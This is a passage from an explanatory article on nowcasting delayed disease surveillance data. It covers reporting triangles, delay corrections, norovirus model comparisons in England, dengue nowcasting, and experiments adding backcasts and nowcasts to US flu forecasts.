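| 1 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 48 | 48 | 24 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 56 | 56 | – | 112 | 140 |
| 4 | 60 | – | – | 60 | 150 |

The empty cells are in the bottom right corner, and modellers call the filled cells of the most recent rows the reporting triangle. The "same week" column has risen every week, although the totals so far make it look as if the outbreak peaked in week 2 and has since halved.

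As before, $x_t^{(s)}$ is the count for week $t$ as it stood on issue date $s$, and $y_t$ is the final total. If a share $\pi(k)$ of cases usually arrives within $k$ weeks, then $x_t^{(s)}$ is about $\pi(s-t)\,y_t$, and dividing by the share gives the simplest nowcast:

$$\hat y_t = \frac{x_t^{(s)}}{\pi(s-t)}.$$

The counts for weeks 1 and 2 are complete. Of their 220 cases, 88 (40%) arrived in the same week and 176 (80%) within one week. Dividing the counts so far by these fractions gives nowcasts of $60/0.4 = 150$ for week 4 and $112/0.8 = 140$ for week 3.

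Now suppose laboratories have slowed down and only 30% of week 4's cases have arrived. The true total is $60/0.3 = 200$, so the nowcast of 150 is 25% too low. In general, the nowcast divided by the true total equals the true share of cases that have arrived divided by the assumed share, here $0.3/0.4$. A forecaster cannot detect the slowdown from the count of 60 alone, because 150 cases at the usual speed and 200 at the slower speed both produce it. The forecaster needs other evidence, such as the trend in earlier weeks or a phone call to the laboratories.

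Insurers developed this kind of correction, known as the chain ladder method, to estimate claims for events that had happened but had not yet been reported. Epidemiologists used similar methods for AIDS in the 1980s and 1990s. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a free software package that implements the method. This version also uses the incomplete rows to estimate delays, by comparing neighbouring columns, so the estimates can follow recent changes. It calculates a range around the nowcast by repeating the procedure on past dates and measuring the errors.

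The shares have to come from the same group of patients as the counts being nowcast. In German COVID-19 hospital data, Johnson and colleagues found an average delay of 3.7 days for children under five and 5.9 days for people aged 35 to 59. Using the national delays for the young children more than doubled the WIS, mostly because the nowcasts were too high.

Even with the right shares, dividing by a very small one gives a poor estimate. NFIDD's *Nowcasting concepts*, a session of the training course mentioned earlier, simulates an outbreak with known delays and cuts the data off after day 70. Dividing its counts by the known shares gives the last column:

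| Day | Fell ill | Reported by the cutoff | Share expected by then | Reported ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 63 | 51 | 94% | 54 |
| 66 | 64 | 58 | 89% | 65 |
| 67 | 75 | 57 | 78% | 73 |
| 68 | 78 | 34 | 58% | 59 |
| 69 | 69 | 20 | 27% | 74 |
| 70 | 84 | 4 | 2.3% | 175 |

About two reports were expected for day 70, but by chance there were four, so the estimate is twice the true value. One report would have given an estimate of 44, and none would have given zero. NFIDD improves on this by adding a random walk, which assumes that each day's level is close to the previous day's. The estimate for day 70 then depends mostly on the days before it, and the four reports change it only slightly.

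### Five models and an average

The norovirus data were positive laboratory tests from the winter of 2023–24, with repeat tests from the same infection removed. Each case had a specimen date, when someone took the sample, and a report date, when the result entered the national database. Few results arrived on the same day, the most common delay was one or two days, and most arrived within a week. On a typical Sunday, about 20% of the cases from the week just ending were still missing.

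For each Sunday in the test, each model estimated the final daily counts for the week ending that day. Mellor and colleagues ran the test afterwards, using report dates to reconstruct what the database had held each Sunday. They treated a count as final after 50 days. They chose each model's settings on four weeks in October 2023, then refitted the models every week until 10 March 2024.

Two of the models used the partial counts. One was a generalised additive model, which adds up smooth curves. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* introduced the approach. The expected number of cases with samples from day $t$ and a delay of $d$ days is $\mu_{t,d}$, where

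$$\log \mu_{t,d} = \beta + f(t) + g(d) + a_{\text{weekday}(t)} + b_{\text{weekday}(t+d)}.$$

The curve $f$ follows the epidemic, $g$ describes the delay, and $a$ and $b$ adjust for the weekday of the sample and of the report. Because the left side is a logarithm, $\mu_{t,d}$ is the epidemic level multiplied by a delay factor, as in the simple correction. The model keeps the cases that have arrived and simulates the missing cells many times to get a range. It was fitted to the latest 56 days and allowed delays of up to 14 days.

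The other was epinowcast, a software package that estimates the epidemic and the delays together. It is Bayesian, so it starts from rough prior assumptions and updates them with the data. The expected final count $\lambda_t$ changes each day by a random growth rate, and the delays follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of late reports. The expected count in each cell is $\lambda_t\,p_d$, where $p_d$ is the probability of a delay of $d$ days. This model allowed delays of up to seven days.

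A Bayesian time-series model dropped the last seven days, whose counts were still partial, and estimated them from the level, slope and weekday pattern of the previous 60 days. Its estimates are nowcasts, but it had only the inputs of a forecast one to seven days ahead. A second version added a proxy signal: daily counts of symptoms that people had entered on NHS 111 online, the health service's website for non-emergency advice. These counts were complete on the same day.

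The baseline repeated the count from the same day a week earlier and gave no range. Mellor and colleagues also averaged the predictions of the additive model, epinowcast and the plain time-series model. The table shows the WIS and the mean absolute error, in cases, for single days and for weekly totals.

| Model | Uses partial counts | Daily WIS | Daily error | Weekly WIS | Weekly error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
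| Additive model | Yes | 2.29 | 3.39 | 11.56 | 16.00 |
| Average of three models | In part | 2.64 | 3.80 | 11.98 | 19.35 |
| epinowcast | Yes | 3.03 | 4.07 | 15.61 | 22.35 |
| Time series | No | 4.57 | 7.18 | 21.19 | 34.04 |
| Baseline | No | 7.73 | 7.73 | 29.74 | 29.74 |
| Time series with NHS 111 | No | 10.28 | 15.36 | 67.44 | 100.35 |

### Why the partial counts helped

The additive model's daily error was less than half that of the time-series model. Most of its advantage came from the early days of the week. By Sunday, results from Monday's samples had had six days to arrive, so the model only had to estimate the small share still missing. Almost no results had arrived for Sunday itself, so the model had to extend its curve much as a forecast would, and its advantage was smaller.

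The time-series model beat the baseline on the weighted interval score (WIS), but mainly because the baseline gave no uncertainty ranges. The two models' daily errors were close, at 7.18 and 7.73, and the time-series model was worse on weekly totals. So without the partial counts, a fairly elaborate model gave central estimates little better than repeating last week's counts.

The gap between the two delay-correcting models is harder to interpret. Part of it comes from epinowcast's wider ranges, which include uncertainty about the delays. But epinowcast's 90% ranges contained the weekly total 96% of the time, against 78% for the additive model, so the additive model's weekly ranges were too narrow. Epinowcast's estimates were also too low, particularly for the early days of the week. The seven-day limit on delays is a likely cause. Some results take longer than a week, but with the limit,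 the model adds almost nothing to Monday's count on Sunday.

These percentages only fit a total of 23 weeks, which is the 19 test weeks plus the four October weeks used to choose the settings. The published averages are therefore probably not entirely out of sample, but the October weeks had few cases, which limits their effect on the scores.

A simple correction gives much of the benefit. Johnson and colleagues applied their method to the same norovirus data, using the same 56 days of training data as the additive model. Their nowcasts were visibly closer to the final counts than the repeat-last-week baseline, but worse than the additive model's and slightly worse than epinowcast's.

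### The week ending 14 January

In the week ending 14 January 2024, an unusually small share of the cases had been reported by Sunday. Both delay-correcting models scaled up the low count by the usual factor, so their estimates were well below the final figure. The same error occurred in the invented example, where reporting slowed from 40% to 30%. The time-series model was unaffected because it excluded that week's counts. Averaging the three models reduced the error, though over the whole winter the average was slightly worse than the additive model alone.

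Mellor and colleagues conclude that forecasting methods are more reliable when reporting patterns change. This makes sense, since those methods don't use the partial counts that such changes distort. But the evidence comes largely from this one week, and if cases had really jumped that week, the partial counts would have shown it and the time-series model would have missed it.

When modellers know that reporting has changed, they can correct for it. During the 2022 mpox outbreak, laboratories in England added a day of processing from 30 June. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* therefore added a day to the delay of every earlier case, so that past delays matched the new practice, and made a similar adjustment when weekend processing was cut back in July. For nowcasts by specimen date, this raised the coverage of the 95% ranges from 91% to 94% and improved the interval score from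 3.44 to 3.27. Most of the gain came in early July, just after the change. The modellers knew about the change because they worked with the people who processed the data.

### Why the symptom data did not help

Adding NHS 111 symptoms more than doubled the time-series model's daily WIS. Mellor and colleagues suggest that people may not report symptoms online any earlier than they are tested, and that the symptom categories may be too broad, since other winter infections also cause fever and stomach trouble. They add that the model may have failed to capture the relationship between symptoms and norovirus counts.

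The comparison also did not isolate the effect of the NHS 111 data. The version with those data was trained on 150 days instead of 60, and its settings allowed the underlying level to change much less from day to day. Some of its extra error may come from these differences. The settings came from October, before the winter wave, when there was little change for the symptom counts to explain. The study did not test adding the symptom counts to a model that already used the partial counts.

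Proxy signals such as internet searches have worked for norovirus in other settings. *Comparison of statistical approaches to predicting norovirus laboratory reports* (2023) forecast English laboratory reports four weeks ahead. A regression that included internet searches did best before the COVID-19 pandemic, but a time-series model with no outside data did best after it began. The pandemic changed people's behaviour and the reporting of norovirus, so a relationship between searches and reports learned in earlier years could easily have broken down.

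### When few cases arrive at first

By Sunday, about 80% of a week's norovirus cases had arrived. Some other systems are much slower. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* (McGough, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) tested a method called NobBS on two diseases with very different reporting speeds. Dengue cases in Puerto Rico need a laboratory test, and about 4% were in the first weekly count, compared with 82% of flu-like illness cases in the US. The typical error of NobBS, relative to the number of cases, was 0.60 for dengue and 0.07 for flu-like illness.

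If the first count includes 4% of cases, each report in it stands for 25 cases. In August 1998 and again in August 2010, the first count of dengue cases rose by 16 or 17 in one week, after typically changing by two or three a week for ten weeks. If the share was still 4%, 16 extra reports would mean 400 extra cases. NobBS greatly overestimated dengue both times and corrected the estimate the following week.

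NobBS limits such errors by linking each week to the one before, with a random walk like the one in the training course. McGough and colleagues compared it with an established method that estimates the delays but treats the weeks as unrelated. That method gave no estimate for the 45% of dengue weeks with no early reports. In the other weeks its relative error was 1.24, against 0.46 for NobBS. For flu, where most of the count is already in, the established method's point estimates were slightly better than those of NobBS, but its 95% ranges were so narrow that they never contained the final figure.

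Variable reporting delays make nowcasts less accurate even when the disease is the same. McGough and colleagues took the real flu totals and simulated faster reporting in weeks with many cases, as might happen when doctors are alert to an outbreak. The relative error of NobBS rose from 0.07 to 0.30, and that of the other method rose from 0.06 to 0.62.

Learning the delays from recent weeks only can make nowcasts worse. For dengue, a five-week window gave better estimates of the delays but far worse nowcasts, with a relative error of 7.4, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for windows of 12 weeks or more. Five weeks were too few to estimate how much cases normally vary from week to week, so the nowcasts sometimes jumped wildly.

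### What to do with incomplete weeks in a forecast

A forecast starts from the most recent weeks' counts, so errors in those counts carry over into the forecast. Beesley, Osthus and Del Valle (2022), in *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling*, compared ways of handling reporting delays on the Puerto Rican dengue data and on US flu data, using two forecasting models. They scored estimates for the current week and for one and four weeks ahead.

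- *Drop the newest weeks.* This improved the dengue forecasts, but for national flu it left the error the same or made it worse. In simulations based on dengue, dropping beat using the raw counts when the first report held less than about half of the final total.
- *Use the raw counts.* The forecasts were too low for dengue and national flu, and their 95% ranges contained the final figure far too rarely.
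- *Scale them up.* Dividing by the usual share helped, but it was unstable for dengue when there were few cases. The 95% ranges covered about 65% of outcomes, because the forecasting model treated the scaled counts as exact.
- *Model the missing part.* One way is to run the forecast from many plausible versions of the recent weeks, as Brooks and colleagues do. On the dengue data, this raised the coverage to nearly 90%. Another is to build the expected share into the forecasting model itself.

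No correction reliably improved the forecasts for state-level flu. One of the two forecasting models did better on average with the raw counts than with any of the corrections. The first report already included between 70% and 90% of flu cases, which left little to correct, and some states' reporting changed a great deal from one season to the next. In Vermont in 2017–18, the counts often went down after the first report, so scaling them up would have moved them in the wrong direction.

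Beesley and colleagues also simulated seasons in which reporting changed abruptly. Suppose the first report usually holds 5% of cases, but one year it holds 50%. The usual correction multiplies the count by 20 when it should multiply by 2, so the estimate is ten times too high. If the first report instead usually holds 50% and one year holds 5%, the estimate is a tenth of the true count, which is still closer than the raw count, at a twentieth. They conclude that correcting too little is safer than correcting far too much.

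Estimating the share from the current season gave better results. This method compares the first report for each recent week with the latest figure for the same week. The latest figures are themselves incomplete, so the method tends to correct too little, but it adapts within weeks.

It can also help to take a weighted average of the partial count and an estimate from a proxy, such as searches, with more weight on the count as it becomes more complete. Beesley and colleagues suggest this only when the first report includes less than half of the final count and the proxy's correlation with the final counts is above 0.5.

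By the same rule of thumb, a norovirus forecaster should keep the newest week, since about 80% of its count has arrived by Sunday. UKHSA's practice of leaving that week out still makes sense for a published chart, because the raw counts would show a false decline every week.

### Counting by event or by report

A health agency could avoid revisions by counting cases on the day they are reported, because those totals never change and need no nowcast. On day 70 of the simulated outbreak from NFIDD, cases by date of report were rising fast, while cases by date of illness seemed to be levelling off or falling. The outbreak was still growing, so the counts by report date showed the correct trend here, but they also reflect weekends, holidays and backlogs, and they lag behind the epidemic. A hospital planner needs to know how many people are falling ill, regardless of when their cases are reported.

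The date used to count cases can change when an epidemic appears to peak. In the mpox outbreak, cases peaked at the end of June by specimen date, about two weeks earlier by symptom date and in early July by report date. Symptom dates are closest to infection, but health teams recorded them for over 90% of cases before June and only about half from mid-July, which distorted the curve. The US variant project, described in *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States*, counts virus sequences by sample date because samples are taken during the infection, but counts for past days keep growing for weeks.

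Predicting cases by report date is also a different task from predicting them by sample date. In the invented triangle, the cases reported in week 5 will be the next diagonal: 28 late reports from week 3, 60 from week 4 and the first reports from week 5. If week 5 has 160 cases, 64 of them will be reported that week, for a total of 152 reports. More than half of these are for people who have already given a sample, so predicting next week's reports is partly a nowcast, but there are no partial counts to use when predicting the 160 cases in week 5.

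*Regional now- and forecasting for data reported with delay* makes all of these predictions with one model for 412 German districts. From spring to December 2020, the nowcasts had much smaller errors than the other predictions.

The difference was clear on 11 November 2020, soon after Germany introduced new restrictions. The model had no information about them and extrapolated the growth of the previous three weeks, so its forecasts for the coming week were much too high. Its nowcasts stayed fairly accurate because the restrictions could not change the number of cases that local health offices had already registered.

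## US flu forecasts with and without an estimate of the missing week

Entrants in the FluSight contest of the 2010s worked from an official series whose newest figures were provisional and which stopped at week $t$, even though week $t+1$ was over by the Monday deadline. A backcast can estimate the revised figures, and a nowcast can estimate week $t+1$. Brooks and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Osthus and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran controlled experiments to measure how much these estimates improve a forecast. Both teams used the percentage of outpatient visits for flu-like illness, the contest's target at the time. CDC's forecasts are now mainly for hospital admissions, so the scores below are for a target that is no longer the main one.

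### How far the first figures moved

The flu figure is a percentage, so late reports can move it up or down, whereas a count of norovirus cases mostly grows. *Pancasting* (Brooks, 2020), a doctoral thesis on the Carnegie Mellon system, gives several reasons for the changes in the flu figure. Clinics that report late may see more flu-like illness than the others, or less. A large provider may send several weeks of data at once, and CDC sometimes removes a provider's data.

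Osthus and colleagues compared each figure for the country and its ten health regions with the version CDC was publishing on 2 March 2018. First figures changed by up to a quarter, but the remaining change was usually below 5% once a figure was ten weeks old and usually below 2.5% after forty weeks.

Brooks and colleagues found that the first published figures tend to be too low early in the season and too high towards its end. A forecaster who uses them without correction will therefore tend to predict a peak that is too low and too late and, later in the winter, an epidemic that lasts too long.

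A small revision can move the date of a season's peak by weeks. In the region covering New York, New Jersey, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, the figures published on 24 May 2015 put the peak of the 2014–15 season at 5.22%, in the week of 25 January. The March 2018 version put it at 5.25%, in the week of 21 December, five weeks earlier (not six, as Osthus and colleagues write). The season had two weeks with nearly equal values, and the revisions changed which was higher.

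This mattered for the contest because teams predicted the height and week of the season's peak and the season's onset, as well as the next four weeks. Onset is the first of three consecutive weeks at or above a baseline that CDC sets for each region. A forecaster in May 2015 could reasonably have given a late January peak a probability of 1, and would then have received the minimum score against the later data.

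### Drawing the past, then the missing week, then the rest

Brooks and colleagues built a forecast in three linked steps. Let $T$ be the last week of the season. The probability of a whole season's curve of final figures, given the information set on issue date $s$, splits into three factors:

$$p(y_{1:T} \mid I_s) = \underbrace{p(y_{1:t} \mid I_s)}_{\text{backcast}} \times \underbrace{p(y_{t+1} \mid y_{1:t}, I_s)}_{\text{nowcast}} \times \underbrace{p(y_{t+2:T} \mid y_{1:t+1}, I_s)}_{\text{forecast}}.$$

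This is an exact rule of probability. The approximations come in the three models that supply the factors.

The backcaster learns from an archive of old data versions. If this season's figure for some week is three weeks old, the backcaster samples at random from the changes to three-week-old figures in past seasons, with more weight on changes from the same time of year and on figures of a similar size. It adds the sampled change to the current figure, then repeats this for the next week, where the draw depends on the value it has just drawn.

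The nowcaster supplies an estimate for week $t+1$. Brooks and colleagues used a system run by their own research group, Delphi. According to its documentation, *ILI Nearby Nowcast*, the system combined signals such as visits to Wikipedia and to CDC's web pages into one estimate with a standard deviation. The national and regional estimates came out seven days before CDC's first figure. Delphi has not updated the system since September 2022.

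The forecaster then predicts the change from the previous week, one week at a time. It finds past situations with a similar level last week, total for the season so far, total weighted toward recent weeks, and most recent change. It draws one of the changes that followed those situations, adds it to the current level, and treats the result as if CDC had published it before drawing the next change. For most of the season it also uses changes from neighbouring weeks of the year, but around Christmas it uses only the same week in earlier years, so that the holiday jump stays in the right week.

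In the invented example from earlier, the newest published figure is 2.0%. In one run, the backcaster revises it to 2.2%, the nowcaster draws 2.5% for the missing week, and the forecaster adds 0.4 and then 0.3 percentage points to reach 2.9% and 3.2%. In another run, the backcaster might revise it to 1.9%, the nowcaster might draw 2.1%, and the curve might then flatten. After about 2,000 runs, the forecast probability of a peak in a given week is the share of curves that peak in that week.

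Each step should depend on the one before, because independent draws would sometimes pair a past that CDC had revised upwards with a low value for the missing week, which the forecaster would treat as a sudden fall. In the 2018 experiment, the draw for week $t+1$ came straight from the nowcasting system and did not depend on the drawn past. Brooks's thesis links the two steps with a regression that takes both the nowcast and the drawn past as inputs.

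### What each repair was worth

Brooks and colleagues fed the same forecaster six sets of inputs:

- the finalised figures, which no forecaster had at the time
- the real-time figures, taken at face value
- the real-time figures with a backcast
- the backcast plus a nowcast in the form of a normal distribution
- the backcast plus a nowcast with a wider spread in the tails
- the backcast plus a mixture of the wide-tailed nowcast (85%) and the forecaster's own prediction for that week (15%)

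They ran all six variants for every week from October to May in six seasons, 2010–11 to 2015–16, for the ten regions and the country. The score was the plain log score, with ranges 0.1 percentage points wide and a floor of −10. They trained the models for each season on all the other seasons, including later ones. This is a kind of leakage, because data from 2015 would not have been available in 2011. But it applied to all six variants, so it probably affects their absolute scores more than the differences between them.

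Forecasts made from finalised data scored about the same as or better than those made from real-time data, for every target and every week of the season. Testing a model on today's version of the flu series can therefore overstate how well it would have forecast in real time.

The backcast recovered much of the difference, mainly in forecasts of the onset and peak made after the time of year when they usually occur. Suppose the baseline is 2.1% and the last three figures are 2.1%, 2.2% and 2.4%. A model that treats these figures as final gives a probability of 1 to an onset three weeks ago. If CDC later revises the first figure to 2.0%, the onset moves and the model scores −10. With a backcast, some of the sampled histories start below the baseline, so the model keeps some probability for a later onset.

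The 2018 paper shows these results only as curves. Brooks's thesis gives numbers for the same forecaster, with a different backcaster and a nowcaster that takes the Delphi system's estimate as one of its inputs:

| Target | Real-time figures | With backcast | With backcast and nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | −1.89 | −1.38 | −1.38 |
| Peak week | −1.98 | −1.89 | −1.85 |
| Peak height | −3.75 | −3.10 | −3.09 |
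| 1 week ahead | −2.75 | −2.69 | −2.60 |
| 2 weeks ahead | −2.94 | −2.94 | −2.80 |
| 3 weeks ahead | −3.12 | −3.11 | −3.00 |
| 4 weeks ahead | −3.23 | −3.24 | −3.15 |
| Average | −2.81 | −2.62 | −2.55 |

The backcast raised the typical (geometric average) probability on the true onset week from 0.15 to 0.25 but barely changed the forecasts for the next four weeks. The nowcast improved the scores for all four of those weeks by 0.09 to 0.14 but barely changed the forecasts of the onset and the height of the peak. A gain of 0.14 means that the typical probability on the true value rose by about 15%.

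Scores from the same season and region are correlated, so these differences are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent forecasts. For that reason, Brooks and colleagues give only rough error bars. They say the backcast's effect on the short-term targets could be due to chance.

### The nowcast that was too confident

In the 2018 experiment, all three nowcasts improved the forecasts for two to four weeks ahead. At "1 week ahead", the week the nowcast estimates directly, the nowcast with a normal distribution scored worse than no nowcast because its tails were too thin.

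The system's estimate for the first week of 2020 shows how this happens. The national figure was 6.08%, with a standard deviation of 0.126 points. The table shows the probability that two distributions with this centre and scale give to a range 0.1 points wide. The second is Student's $t$ with two degrees of freedom, the wide-tailed form that Brooks and colleagues tried.

| Where the final figure falls | Normal distribution | Student's $t$ |
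|---|---|---|
| At the estimate, 6.08% | 0.31 (log score −1.2) | 0.27 (−1.3) |
| Half a point higher, 6.58% | 0.00017 (−8.7) | 0.011 (−4.5) |

When the estimate is right, the normal distribution scores 0.13 better than the $t$, but when the estimate is half a point off, the normal scores more than 4 worse. One such miss in about 30 weeks cancels the advantage. Half a point is 8% of the level in this example, and revisions alone can be larger than that.

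The same thin tails did little harm at longer horizons. This makes sense because the forecaster adds its own week-to-week uncertainty to the starting value, and by the second or third week that uncertainty makes up most of the forecast's spread.

### One forecaster, three versions of the missing week

The Los Alamos experiment began because some of the best flu forecasting systems used no internet data, although many studies had found that such data improve a forecast. Most of those studies had added the data to a simple model. Among the seven entrants in the second year of CDC's contest, the two best used no internet data. The Carnegie Mellon system that CDC ranked first of fourteen in 2015–16 did not use a nowcast. Osthus and colleagues' own Dynamic Bayesian Model (DBM), which combines a model of how an infection spreads with a flexible statistical part, uses only CDC's flu figures. In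 a comparison on national data, it beat every entrant in the 2015–16 and 2016–17 contests.

So they asked whether a nowcast could improve a model that was already good, and ran three versions of it:

- *No nowcast.* DBM starts from the last published week.
- *Search-based nowcast.* A regression on 573 Google queries estimates the missing week, and DBM treats the estimate as if CDC had published it.
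- *Perfect nowcast.* DBM receives the true value for the missing week, in the March 2018 version. Nobody could do this in real time.

For all the other weeks, the three versions used the figures available on the issue date and handled revisions in the same way. If $x$ is the published figure, $n$ the number of weeks since its first release and $y^*$ the model's own estimate, the revised estimate is

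$$\tilde y = \left(\tfrac{0.75}{n}\right)^2 y^* + \left[1 - \left(\tfrac{0.75}{n}\right)^2\right] x.$$

The model's estimate has a weight of 56% at $n = 1$, 14% at $n = 2$ and 6% at $n = 3$. This correction is cruder than the Carnegie Mellon backcast, and Osthus and colleagues chose the 0.75 by judgement.

Each version made forecasts for 11 locations, 5 seasons (2012–13 to 2016–17) and 25 weeks per season, or 1,375 occasions, with the contest's seven targets on each. The measure was *forecast skill*, the exponentiated average of CDC's lenient log score. Let $p_i$ be the probability that forecast $i$ gave to outcomes close to the truth, meaning within 0.5 percentage points for flu levels and within one week for the onset and the peak week. Then

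$$\text{skill} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(-10,\ \ln p_i)\right).$$

The average punishes complete misses heavily. A model that gives 0.4 nineteen times and then zero once has a skill of 0.25.

| Version | Average skill | Gain over no nowcast | Same gap in the 2016–17 contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nowcast | 0.368 | – | – |
| Search-based nowcast | 0.402 | 0.034 | 1st to 7th place |
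| Perfect nowcast | 0.442 | 0.074 | 1st to 11th place |

The last column compares each gain with the spread of scores among the 30 models in that contest. In relative terms, the search-based nowcast raised the probability that forecasts typically gave to values near the truth by 9%, and the perfect nowcast raised it by 20%. The search-based version was at least as good as the plain one on every target, and better in every location and every season. Its gain was close to that of the perfect nowcast in two western regions, but small in the region around New York and in the 2012–13 and 2015–16 seasons.

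### Why the perfect version is a ceiling

The perfect nowcast shows the most that DBM could gain from nowcasting. Better search terms, a better regression or a new data source could improve the estimate of the missing number, but no estimate can be closer than the number itself. Osthus and colleagues conclude that a nowcast alone would probably not be enough to reach an average skill of 0.5, so someone who needed that skill would have to improve the forecaster in some other way.

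DBM did not treat the perfect value as exact. It still applied the revision formula to that value and mixed it with the model's own estimate, which is why the skill at "1 week ahead" stayed below 1. A version of DBM that weighted its input according to the input's accuracy could have scored higher on that target, so the ceiling is not a strict upper limit.

The ceiling also assumes that only one week is missing. The "2 weeks ahead" target week had already begun by the contest's Monday deadline, so a nowcaster with daily search data could soon have started estimating it too. Osthus and colleagues expect that nowcasting both weeks would raise the scores further. The figure of 0.442 is for DBM, and a model that is worse at extrapolating one week has more to gain from being given that week's true value.

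### Why the gain fades with distance

Osthus and colleagues found that adding a nowcast improved forecasts most at "1 week ahead", less at two to four weeks, and very little for the onset and the peak. The pattern held even with the perfect nowcast, so poor search data cannot explain it.

A simple model reproduces the pattern. Suppose the flu level changes each week by an unpredictable amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the best forecast is the last known value. The forecast error $h$ weeks after the last published figure then has variance $h\sigma^2$. Knowing the missing week's value removes one of the $h$ weekly changes from the error and reduces the variance to $(h-1)\sigma^2$. The table gives the typical error in units of $\sigma$.

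| Weeks after the last figure | No nowcast | Perfect nowcast | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 29% |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 18% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 13% |

An epidemic that grew last week will probably grow this week, so flu is not really a random walk. But the random-walk model fits some real errors closely. The mean squared errors of Kandula and Shaman's forecasts from past CDC data alone rose by about 0.3 with each further week ahead.

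The onset and the peak are usually even further from the last figure. In early November, the missing week is one of perhaps ten weeks between the last figure and the peak. Late in the season, the peak has passed and the missing week has little bearing on it.

Brooks's results only partly fit this pattern. The nowcast's gain in log score fell from 0.14 at two weeks to 0.09 at four, as the model predicts, but was also only 0.09 at one week. A real nowcast has its own error, which is all that matters at one week.

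### December and early January

Averaged over the season, the search-based nowcast helped. But in December and early January, when flu usually rises fastest and hospitals most need a forecast, it made the short-term forecasts worse than having no nowcast. The perfect nowcast helped in every week of the season, so the problem was the search-based estimates, not DBM's use of an extra week. Osthus and colleagues suggest that the estimates were biased at that time of year.

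They do not test why. One likely reason is that the regression used only search volumes as predictors, without the calendar or past CDC figures. Part of the Christmas jump in the official percentage comes from people skipping routine visits, which search volumes don't measure, so an estimate from searches would tend to miss the jump. DBM learns from the shape of earlier seasons and may have anticipated the jump better without the estimate. If the estimate for the missing week was too low, the epidemic would have appeared to be slowing, and DBM would have lowered its forecasts for the following weeks as well.

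In the random-walk model, let the nowcast's error variance be $r\sigma^2$. A forecaster who treats the nowcast as the true value has an error variance of $(h-1+r)\sigma^2$, which is larger than the $h\sigma^2$ they would have without it whenever $r > 1$. So the nowcast helps only if it is more accurate than the forecaster's own guess for the missing week, which is harder when that guess is already good.

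There is a way around this. If the two estimates have independent errors, one can average them with weights that reflect their accuracy, and the variance for the missing week becomes

$$\frac{r}{1+r}\,\sigma^2,$$

which is always below $\sigma^2$. With $r = 2$, plugging the nowcast in doubles the variance, while averaging cuts it by a third. The weights have to be right for the time of year, though, and a nowcast that is reliably too low in December needs a correction before anyone averages it. The gap between the search-based and perfect versions was 0.040, more than the searches had gained, so there was plenty of room for improvements of this sort.

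### Do the results hold for other forecasters?

Osthus and colleagues say that their conclusions are specific to DBM. They expect the general pattern to hold for other models, because it is hard to imagine one in which knowing next week's value would help much in predicting the height of the season's peak. That seems right about how the gain fades, but it is less clear that every model gains at all.

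Brooks's thesis tests this directly, by giving the same backcasts and nowcasts to several forecasters. These are the average log scores over all seven targets:

| Forecaster | Real-time figures | With backcast | With backcast and nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week-by-week changes, four features | −2.81 | −2.62 | −2.55 |
| Week-by-week changes, last value only | −2.92 | −2.59 | −2.53 |
| Smooth-curve regression | −3.24 | −3.18 | −2.98 |
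| Endings of past seasons | −3.15 | −3.37 | −3.28 |
| Reshaped past seasons, version 1 | −4.65 | −5.01 | −5.45 |
| Reshaped past seasons, version 2 | −3.89 | −4.28 | −4.99 |

Adding the estimated week improved three forecasters and made three worse. The three that got worse did not use the draws as intended. Two of them, which reshape past seasons, averaged all the drawn curves into one and treated it as observed data, discarding the uncertainty. The third, which attaches the endings of past seasons, used only a sparse sample of the draws. Under CDC's lenient score, the losses were much smaller, and one of the three improved slightly.

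In *Improved forecasts of influenza-associated hospitalization rates with Google Search Trends*, Kandula, Pei and Shaman (2019) of Columbia University found a gain with another type of model and another flu measure. They forecast the rate of hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed flu, using data from a network of about 250 hospitals in 13 states. Their epidemic model included the effect of humidity on how fast flu spreads. The log scores cover six age groupings and the seasons 2014–15 to 2016–17, and count any rate within 10% of the truth as correct.

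| Target | Surveillance only | With backcast | With backcast and nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week ahead | −2.73 | −2.33 | −2.13 |
| 2 weeks ahead | −2.89 | −2.57 | −1.64 |
| 3 weeks ahead | −2.99 | −2.74 | −2.78 |
| 4 weeks ahead | −3.10 | −2.90 | −2.87 |
| Peak week | −1.65 | −1.74 | −1.73 |
| Peak height | −2.35 | −1.87 | −1.87 |
| Average | −2.62 | −2.36 | −2.17 |

The nowcast's extra gain was at one and two weeks ahead, with almost none at three and four, which agrees with the Los Alamos result. Oddly, with the nowcast, the two-week forecasts scored better than the one-week forecasts. Kandula and colleagues explain that the one-week forecast is the nowcast itself, while the two-week forecast comes from the epidemic model, and they conclude that the nowcast needs work.

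The backcast improved the hospital forecasts for all four coming weeks, whereas in Brooks's table of outpatient forecasts it improved only the first, and only a little. It helped more with the hospital data because the first hospital rate is nearly always too low, as hospitals often finish linking test results to admissions weeks later. For people aged 18 to 49 in the last week of 2013, the first rate was 1.1 per 100,000 and the final rate was 2.4. Brooks reports that the median first figure in this system was 40% too low, and that forecasts for the following week were 42% too low when they started from such figures. Outpatient figures err in both directions, so correcting them matters less for the average forecast.

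Beesley and colleagues tried two further forecasters on the national outpatient data. They found that forecasts from uncorrected figures did relatively well just after the peak in seasons when flu fell sharply. Their corrections seem to have been slow to follow the fall.

All of these tests were retrospective and used the same few American winters. The Carnegie Mellon and Los Alamos experiments share four seasons, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent tests would be. Neither covers a pandemic. Brooks and colleagues could not test forecasts for 2009 because the archive of regional data versions begins only late that year, and they left the 2009–10 season out of the training data. A forecaster that learns from past winters would have had little relevant data in spring 2009, so a good estimate of the missing week might have improved its forecasts by far more than 0.074.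 But Google Flu Trends badly underestimated that wave, so the nowcast could also have failed then.

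## COVID-19 indicators used for both the present and the weeks ahead

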